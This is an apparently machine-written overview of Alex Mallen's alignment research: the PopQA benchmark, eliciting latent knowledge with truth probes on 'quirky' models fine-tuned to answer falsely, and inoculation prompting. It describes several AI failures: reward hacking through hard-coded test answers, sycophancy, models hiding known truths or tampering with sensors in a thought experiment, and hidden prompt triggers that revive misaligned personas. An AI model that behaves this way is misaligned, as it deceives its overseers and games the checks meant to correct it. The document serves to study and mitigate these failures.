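# Alex Mallen's research on latent knowledge, inoculation prompting and AI motivations

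## Background and first work: what a language model knows (2022–2023)

Alex Mallen is an AI alignment researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of powerful AI and how to reduce them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. People mostly judge an AI system by its outputs, which can be misleading, and Mallen's work deals with this problem, which affects the whole field. A model may give a false answer even when it holds the correct information internally. It may also score well in training for reasons its developers would reject if they could see them. Mallen's papers from 2022 to 2024 mostly concern models' knowledge, and since 2025 he has written mainly about how training shapes their motivations.

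Mallen studied computer science at the University of Washington and worked at EleutherAI, a research collective that builds open language models, before joining Redwood's technical staff, according to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The University of Washington's *Goldwater Scholar Alex Mallen aims to make sense of the world* (2022) describes his undergraduate research. He started as a freshman, working with the applied mathematician Nathan Kutz and the postdoc Henning Lange on a method for forecasting quantities such as energy demand thousands of steps ahead. He then helped build a dataset of the mouse visual cortex, and by spring 2022 he was working with EleutherAI members on a model pretrained on chess games. He already named "misalignment with human values" as a problem he hoped to tackle.

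### Some machine-learning basics

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Its output depends on its parameters, which number from several hundred million to many billions in the models discussed here. Developers first set the parameters by pretraining. The network predicts the next word over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good replies to users' questions. Fine-tuning can also teach unwanted habits, and Mallen later worked on inoculation prompting, a technique meant to reduce this problem.

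Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes, layer by layer, on the way to its output. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed while someone uses the model, activations change with every prompt. If a model holds information that its answer leaves out, the activations are the natural place to look for it.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier. A researcher runs the model on perhaps a few thousand statements labeled true or false and saves the list of activations *h* from one layer for each statement. The researcher then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for true statements and low for false ones. The model does not change. On a new statement, the score is supposed to show whether the model internally represents the statement as true. But it may instead track something that correlates with truth in the training statements,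 such as the answer the model is about to give, in which case it can't help identify false answers.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output without an example answer to copy, a scoring procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scorer might be a set of software tests or a human rater, and the score rarely reflects everything the designers wanted. Reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that must pass ten tests can write a working program, or it can write one that recognizes the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. Both programs earn the same reward. In the 2022 profile, Mallen pointed to an older, related problem, in which social media do harm by over-optimizing for engagement.

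### PopQA: which facts a model has

Mallen's work on language models starts with *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), which set out to measure which facts a model has memorized and when it would do better to look facts up. Mallen is the first author, followed by Akari Asai, Victor Zhong, Rajarshi Das, Daniel Khashabi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi.

Existing question sets were heavily skewed towards famous subjects, so the team built its own, PopQA. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object. They wrote a template by hand for each relationship to turn its facts into questions. For example, the film *The White Suit*, the relationship "director" and the object Lazar Ristovski became "Who was the director of The White Suit?" PopQA has 14,282 questions over 16 relationship types, including occupation, author,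 capital and color. Plain random sampling would have produced almost entirely obscure subjects, so the team made the chance of keeping a fact rise with the logarithm of how often the subject's name appeared in a sample of web text.

They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article, as a proxy for how often the web discusses the subject and so how often it appeared in a model's training text. Counting mentions in the training text would have taken a great deal of computation, and OpenAI had not released the text used to train GPT-3. Anyone can also look up page views from the question alone, before knowing the answer.

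The team tested ten models without fine-tuning: four from Meta's OPT family, four from EleutherAI's GPT-Neo family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. A response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. Popularity predicted success for almost every relationship type, and more strongly in larger models. The correlation between log popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the newer GPT-3, davinci-003, and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo.

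Larger models improved mostly on questions about well-known subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and davinci-003 scored 19%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concludes that scaling lowers the popularity a fact needs before a model reliably memorizes it, but that models of practical size would still not memorize much of the long tail of obscure facts. That projection and these percentages are based on models from 2022, so the percentages don't show what a model of 2026 can recall.

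Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of memory, because a model can guess correctly or fail to produce a fact it holds. Models did well on "In what country is…?" even for obscure subjects, probably because names reveal the country, and on questions about color they often just gave a common answer such as red. The team also tried GenRead, which prompts the model to write a background passage before answering. This raised GPT-3's accuracy noticeably but did little for smaller models. Since the passage came entirely from the model's own parameters, GPT-3 evidently held some facts that it didn't produce when asked directly.

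The other remedy was retrieval, in which a search system picked one passage from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and added it to the prompt with the question. With Contriever, a neural search system, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval, and davinci-003's accuracy rose by seven points. The gains came from questions about obscure subjects. On popular subjects, retrieval made little difference or lowered accuracy. A breakdown of davinci-003's answers makes the reason fairly clear.

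| davinci-003 without retrieval | Retrieval result | Share of questions | Passages containing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 24% | 83% |
| Correct | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Correct | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

When retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the search had usually fetched a passage about something else. For example, davinci-003 without retrieval correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but it answered "Noel Black" when given a passage about a director of that name.

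The paper proposes adaptive retrieval, which sets a popularity threshold for each relationship type. The system retrieves a passage for questions below the threshold and otherwise lets the model answer from memory. The team picked the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on 75% of PopQA, tested them on the remaining 25%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best combination used davinci-003 with both Contriever and GenRead and scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method applied to every question. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half. Models under 10 billion parameters gained much less, because their memory was so rarely the better source that the system retrieved passages for nearly every question.

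The result is solid for this kind of question but harder to apply to others. Every PopQA question has its subject and relationship labeled, unlike a question typed by an ordinary user. Mallen and coauthors also caution that they relied on synthetic datasets and that page views change over time.

Researchers still use PopQA, often to test systems that look facts up. *KARLA* (2026), which adds a knowledge base to language models, reports results on a subset of 1,399 little-viewed entities. Newer tests of unaided recall also record whether a model declines to answer. According to *Thomson* (2026), SimpleQA Verified grades each of 1,000 responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. PopQA's accuracy score does not separate the last two.

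### Eliciting latent knowledge

PopQA's correct answers came from Wikidata, so a model's answers could be checked against them. Mallen next took up a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, about questions whose answers no one can check. The problem is usually explained with a thought experiment about a diamond.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor that takes a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief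 take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the two predicted videos would look the same.

The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it could hardly forecast the resulting video correctly otherwise. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds internally, whether or not its answers express it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out when nobody can trust or check the model's answers.

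An obvious approach is to attach a second output, a "reporter", that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest on hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. On easy cases the person is right, so the two give identical answers and training does not favor either. On hard cases the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe whenever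 it looks safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so gets the better score.

Christiano and colleagues searched for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it could still produce a dishonest reporter. For example, the builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, then label what really happened. A reporter that says what the second person would believe fails in training. But a reporter that reasons as well as human concepts allow would pass, and would later miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands. The builder can reply by using AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker answers that gradient descent may find predictive knowledge far more efficiently than any process that has to explain it to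 people. Even if people adopted the most predictive model of the world, it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they could no longer label anything. ARC regards mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

ARC rejected a method if it had a single plausible counterexample, however unlikely the situation. It chose this worst-case standard because it feared that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent others. The standard also let researchers try ideas quickly on simplified cases without waiting for experiments. It was lenient in that it counted only clear failures, in which a model gives a plainly wrong answer to a plain question despite knowing the right answer.

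The counterexamples show that training on easy cases can go wrong, but not how often it does. A method might fail in a hypothetical case and still work on every network that anyone actually trains. Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier than their examples, though they doubt that the mess would make honesty any easier to train. They also say it is unclear which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner still gave ELK as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike problems with public benchmarks, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

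PopQA tests whether a model has a fact, while ELK is the related problem of getting at a fact that the model has but does not state. GenRead shows that a better prompt can sometimes draw out such a fact, but GPT-3 had not been trained to give the wrong answer in that experiment. Where training has rewarded answers that people merely find believable, another prompt may only produce another believable answer, so researchers have to look at the model's activations instead. At EleutherAI, Mallen helped make this testable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to give wrong answers on cue and then searched their activations for the right ones.

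## Reading a model's knowledge when its answers are false (2023–2024)

To measure how well a probe reads a model's hidden knowledge, researchers have to know the truth and know when the model's answers are false. Mallen (first author), Madeline Brumley, Julia Kharchenko and Nora Belrose built models that met both conditions and called them quirky models. These models make systematic errors when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and answer correctly when it contains "Alice".

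The team assembled 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Five cover arithmetic, and the rest ask, for example, whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere or whether a product review is positive. Every question has two answer keys. Alice's is correct, while Bob's follows a simple rule that produces somewhat plausible mistakes. In the addition dataset, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the true sum by one. Since 421 + 36 is 457, the statement "421 + 36 = 557" is false in Alice's key and true in Bob's. The statement "421 + 36 = 458" is false in both.

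Mallen and his colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models. Six of the eight came from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the others were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They mostly used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each quirky model has a single set of parameters, so only the name in the prompt determines which answer key it follows.

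The team also ranked the questions by difficulty, calling the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". Difficulty depended on the size of the numbers in arithmetic and on population for cities, partly because PopQA had shown that popularity predicts what models recall. In the main test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check a model's answers on simple questions and has to rely on the probe for the rest.

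### Probes and how to score them

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's answer are usually the same, so a probe trained there could learn to read either one. On Bob's prompts, the two differ. If the probe still gives the correct answer there, the model has what the team calls context-independent knowledge, a representation of the truth that persists even where the model was trained to output something else. If the probe gives Bob's answer, it has only learned to predict the output. This parallels ARC's distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator.

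The team tried seven linear methods, each on one layer at a time. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. Difference-in-means sets the weights to the average activations for true examples minus the average for false ones. Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how the activations vary around those averages.

The other four methods use contrast pairs. The team appended "True" to a question and recorded the activations, then did the same with "False". Logistic regression and difference-in-means can use the two lists joined together. Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs almost no labels. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities that a probe assigns to the two versions, CCS looks for the probe that minimizes the average of

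(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The left-hand part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, but the right-hand part would then add 0.25, so the total is lower when the probe gives one version a high probability and the other a low one. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so researchers use some labeled examples to settle that. A related method, CRC, subtracts one list of activations from the other in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.

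The team scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost completely backwards.

Early layers gave little signal, and late ones often generalized badly. The team therefore proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule, which picks the earliest layer where

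AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best layer's AUROC − 0.5)

on held-out questions of the kind used in training. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, the rule takes the first layer at 0.88 or above. It needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so a developer could apply it in practice.

Their other measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between an untruthful floor and a truthful ceiling that a probe closes:

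PGR = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to give correct answers on Alice's prompts. In the main test, the rounded averages were 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the best probe. The best probe therefore recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap between floor and ceiling, or about 76%. The reported figure is 75%, and rounding explains the difference.

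### What the probes recovered

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap when the probe was trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, and 75% when the test questions were also harder.

| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference-in-means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
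| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

Logistic regression probes trained on Bob's own prompts with correct labels distinguished true from false statements almost as well as probes did for Alice, with an AUROC of about 0.86 compared with 0.87. Bob's activations therefore contained most of the information that the transferred probes missed. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes tracked the model's output rather than the truth, so the choice of layer mattered a good deal.

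The best method did worse than its average on some datasets. It recovered only 40% of the gap on a dataset of science questions. On state and provincial capitals its PGR was about −100%, but the floor there was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so even a small loss of AUROC produces a large negative PGR.

CCS and CRC were meant to work without labels, so in principle the team could train them on every question, including those nobody can check. When the team did so, PGR fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for CRC. The methods were still useful in that they rarely ended up tracking the model's output. A practitioner could also predict fairly well how a CCS or CRC probe would do on Bob's hard questions from its score on Alice's easy ones.

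When the team used full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, the best method's PGR fell from 76% to 69% in a comparison that left out the largest Pythia model. With Mistral 7B, they also replaced the single question format with a mixture of ten or more for each dataset. The average PGR over all methods fell from 63% to 41%, but nearly all of this drop came from the unsupervised methods. CCS fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the supervised probes barely changed on average. Putting the varied questions inside a standard frame brought the overall average back to 61%.

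### Flagging answers without correcting them

A developer might settle for a warning that an answer is unreliable. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes using such warnings to catch camera tampering in the diamond vault.

Mallen's team combined each question's probe scores from all layers into one list, then computed the mean and spread of these lists on Alice's easy questions. They measured how far each new question's list was from that mean, allowing for the spread (the Mahalanobis distance). They trained this detector without any examples of Bob, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

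Later work makes that number much less impressive. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that every normal prompt had contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could do well just by distinguishing the names. They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and tested on names that were new to the detector. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset except modular addition. On Llama 3.1 8B, detectors still did very well in arithmetic but were close to chance on several other subjects. In some of those cases the model had not properly learned Bob's behavior, which would explain the poor detection. But the model had learned that behavior for city populations and product reviews, where the average AUROCs were only 0.49 and 0.53.

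EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging and says the group was giving the work lower priority. The name problem does not affect the truth probes in the same way, because their training prompts all contained "Alice", so the name could not help them separate true statements from false ones.

### How close this comes to ARC's worst case

The quirky models are a favorable case for probing. Half of their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question, so the truth was useful to the model during training. In arithmetic, Bob's answer also depends on the true one. A model can hardly raise the first digit of the true sum without working out the sum, so its activations should contain the truth. The hemisphere dataset is better evidence because Bob's answer key there depends on whether a city is east or west of Greenwich, which doesn't indicate whether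 it is north or south of the equator. The best method still recovered 92% of the gap on that dataset.

Training also did not penalize a readable representation of the truth, and LoRA left the original parameters in place. Mallen and colleagues caution that their finding may not extend to all natural language models. They also describe a harder case that they did not test, in which a model always uses a mechanism that doesn't track the truth but goes wrong only on questions that people can't check. Every training example for the probe would then come from the wrong mechanism. This is close to the case that worried ARC. ARC's worst-case standard would require ruling it out, which an average over 96 models can't do.

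The team argues that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human judgment, as long as it makes different errors. If a model and a probe are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently, then both are wrong on only 1%. They disagree on 18%, and people can check those questions. I think this is a good reason to keep working on imperfect probes, but it depends on the errors being independent, and a probe that has learned to predict the model's output will repeat the model's errors.

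Better probes have been hard to find. EleutherAI later published VINC-S, a method that began in spring 2023 as an attempt to make CCS more robust. It looks for a direction in the activations that balances four aims: scores should vary widely between statements, stay the same when a statement is rephrased, move in opposite directions for a statement and its negation, and separate any available labeled examples. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of a weighted sum of four matrices that express these aims, so the method needs no repeated trial runs.

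In the quirky-model test from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, the best version of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for plain difference-in-means and 0.611 for CRC. These scores are averaged over all layers and use standardized question formats. The negation requirement, the main idea behind CCS, worsened results in this comparison. The post describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful".

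### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Supervised methods did best on the quirky models, but trustworthy labels are scarce and expensive in the situations ELK addresses. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to spend a fixed labeling budget. They used fine-tuning instead of probes, aiming to get the model to express its knowledge in its answers.

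Mallen and Belrose started from a finding by Burns and colleagues, called weak-to-strong generalization, that a strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's unreliable labels can end up more accurate than those labels. They added the option of buying some good labels. In the main experiments, Qwen-1.5 0.5B produced the weak labels and Llama-3 8B was the strong model. A good label cost $1 in an invented currency, and a weak one usually cost 10 cents. In sequential fine-tuning, their basic method, the strong model trained first on weak labels and then on good ones.

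Averaged over five datasets, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, because there were too few even of those. Buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture beat either kind alone. The weak labels moved the model roughly in the right direction until more of them stopped helping, and the good labels then improved it further.

They also tested variations on the basic method. One put two labeled examples in each prompt during fine-tuning. In another, uncertainty sampling, they spent the money for good labels on the questions where the model was least sure after the weak stage. A third used a training loss that rewards confident predictions. They compared all of these with showing the model examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The table gives the best average accuracy over three datasets for each budget.

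| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| With two examples in the prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| With uncertainty sampling | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| With confidence loss | 59% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Examples in the prompt only | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture for sequential fine-tuning had about 90% weak labels, or roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money spent on each. The largest gain over the basic method was five points, from adding two examples to the prompt with a budget of $65. Many of the other differences were within the variation between training runs. Label quality mattered a lot for the fine-tuning data but hardly at all for the examples in the prompt.

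Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose note that OpenAI's other training may have made this test especially easy.

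Fine-tuning could be drawing out knowledge the model already has or teaching it something new. They argue that it draws out existing knowledge, since a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improved answers to new questions on unrelated subjects. However, all the tasks had two possible answers, and the benchmarks were not clean enough to test methods that need to be right more than 99% of the time.

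### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found some truth probes that work very well and others that work very badly, and the prompts used to train them seem to explain much of the difference. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions and tested on strategic deception. It also cites an average AUROC of 0.376, which is worse than guessing, outside the training domain after reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning never targeted the probe.

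The study's own experiments point to the ambiguity that the quirky models had exposed. Probes trained only where the model answered truthfully scored near zero on deceptive answers, as one would expect if they had learned to track the model's output. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases reached 1.000 at the final layer, even on a model that reinforcement learning had taught to answer falsely, which shows that the truth could still be decoded from that layer. But training on the mixture requires correct labels for cases where the model deceives, and under ELK's assumptions, people don't have those labels for the questions they care about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on models playing personas that contradict the facts, and likewise treats training data as the main difference between the probes.

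Methods that need no labels have worked better for fine-tuning models than for probing them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet model without human labels, and it matched a version trained with human labels.

Other researchers look for more than a true-or-false score. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both from the model's internals and by ordinary prompting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. In an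 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Probes are also moving into practical monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time.

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this kind of work over its older goal of fully explaining how neural networks function. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve,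 evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

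## Asking for bad behavior in training to prevent it later (2025–2026)

Since 2025 Mallen has also worked on keeping training from teaching models unwanted habits, which probes can at best reveal. Weak software tests encourage reward hacking, and raters who like being agreed with encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users they are right. Better supervision would help, but it is expensive and gets harder as models do work that people can't easily check.

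In June 2025 Mallen posted *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*. Several entries would improve supervision, for example by removing flawed tasks or stopping a model from editing its own tests. Another would change the instructions instead, with developers asking the AI to reward hack during training and no longer asking afterwards, so that the reward never encourages it to disobey. This is the core of what researchers began calling inoculation prompting four months later, though the list includes the disclaimer "we don't claim novelty".

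### How inoculation prompting works

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Nevan Wichers ran the experiments in the four main settings, and Aram Ebtekar developed the theory and tested it. Mallen, ninth of the eleven authors, had an advisory role.

One training task in the inoculation prompting research is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor. The prompt includes one test, in which the correct answer for 10 is 2, and the example solution returns 2 for every input. A model fine-tuned on many such examples learns to hard-code answers. Inoculation prompting keeps the bad solution in the data but adds an instruction to the prompt to write code that passes the given test and fails on all other inputs. Developers leave that instruction out at test time,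 and the model tends to write a real solution.

Wichers and colleagues think this works because it takes away the pressure to internalize the behavior. If the model already hard-codes answers when someone asks it to, it can match the training examples without changing much. They sketch this as a formula:

change in the trait = *k* × (*D* − *P*)

*D* is how strongly the training data display the trait, and *P* is how strongly the model displays it before training when given the inoculation prompt. The factor *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training example hard-codes, the inoculation prompt gets the model to hard-code 90% of the time before training, and *k* is 0.8. Training then raises hard-coding under ordinary prompts by only 8 percentage points. If the model never hard-coded before training, even with the prompt, the increase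 would be 80 points.

The formula also predicts that a prompt that brings out a wanted trait will keep the model from learning that trait too. The team checked this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two traits. When the answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity in training blocked nearly all the brevity and kept most of the playfulness. When they were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked the empathy as well, since playful answers tend to be empathetic.

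### Results in four settings

The main experiments used data that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the habit before training and how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Skill | Model | Bad habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Qwen-2 7B base, Mixtral Instruct | Hard-coding the visible test | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
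| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Giving high scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with the user's answer | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive Reddit replies | Qwen-2 7B base | Harassing people | 0.69 |

The team compared inoculation with ordinary training followed by a warning in the test prompt, such as a request for a general solution. On the Python problems, all four inoculation prompts beat this baseline even though every training example was a hack. Two of them made Qwen better at the task than it was before fine-tuning, probably because the hacked examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. Irrelevant requests, such as one to avoid C#, did much worse.

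For the restaurant reviews, the team reversed the link with ambiance at test time, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the flawed data. In the Reddit task, four of five prompts reduced harassment compared with the baseline. In the divisor task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the prompt was far less effective when it began with "Respond" instead.

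The correlations suggest that one could choose a prompt quickly by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that brings out the most bad behavior. This method failed for Qwen-2 on the Python problems. None of the prompts made that model hack before training, presumably because it hadn't learned to follow instructions, yet some of them inoculated it well.

Developers also have to know in advance which behavior to ask for. In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection in two settings. Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave on request, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 base, also complied more often with other harmful instructions. When the data contained no bad behavior, inoculation did not significantly hurt task performance, but it made the Reddit model worse at following instructions.

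Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the same technique in parallel, and Daniel Tan suggested its name. In one experiment in their paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the trained model answered in English but still used capital letters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations.

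*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%, a figure that Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite in *Inoculation Adapters*. This matters because Wichers and colleagues had tested the technique only with supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models.

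### Whether the bad behavior is gone

A model tested without its training prompt may behave better simply because the situation is unfamiliar. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. The model ties what it learns to the training prompt, so removing even an irrelevant sentence from that prompt can suppress a trait, whether wanted or unwanted. Training with many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt weakens the tie to any one wording. In their experiments, this often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too.

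They don't conclude that conditionalization explains all of the measured benefit, and the poor results of irrelevant prompts in the Python experiment support them. But part of the benefit probably comes from the change of prompt, and how much seems to depend on the task.

An August 2026 experiment looked for the missing behavior inside the model by measuring activations along a direction associated with misalignment. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers on 37% of unrelated questions. Inoculation with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" cut this to about 4%, the same as for the original model. Restoring the malicious prompt, however, moved the activations about halfway back towards those of the misaligned model and brought back the bad medical advice in full. Evidently, the model had learned the bad behavior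 and the prompt triggered it.

This switch may not add much danger, because the original model misbehaved about as often when it received the same malicious prompt. An irrelevant training prompt was riskier. After the model was trained with the sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", other harmless facts it had not seen in training, such as one about the number of keys on a piano, also triggered misalignment. These results come from one model and one dataset.

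Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary inoculation prompts can also leave models with unexpected triggers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests with that format. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these almost never gave that name when tested without a system prompt, but restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, the persona also returned with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" or with an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

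Dubiński and colleagues got better results when a model trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, harmless prompts and prompts opposite to the inoculation prompt triggered no misalignment. The exact inoculation prompt still triggered it in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B, so the method isn't dependable. The researchers still consider inoculation potentially useful, provided that developers don't treat a clean result on standard tests as proof that the misalignment is gone.

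Activations might help developers find prompts that revive a suppressed behavior before they release a model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that revive the behavior more strongly also produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

### Newer versions of the method

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small set of added parameters. They first train the adapter on separate data to produce only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Since the first adapter already supplies the bad behavior, training pushes the second less strongly toward it. Before deployment, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

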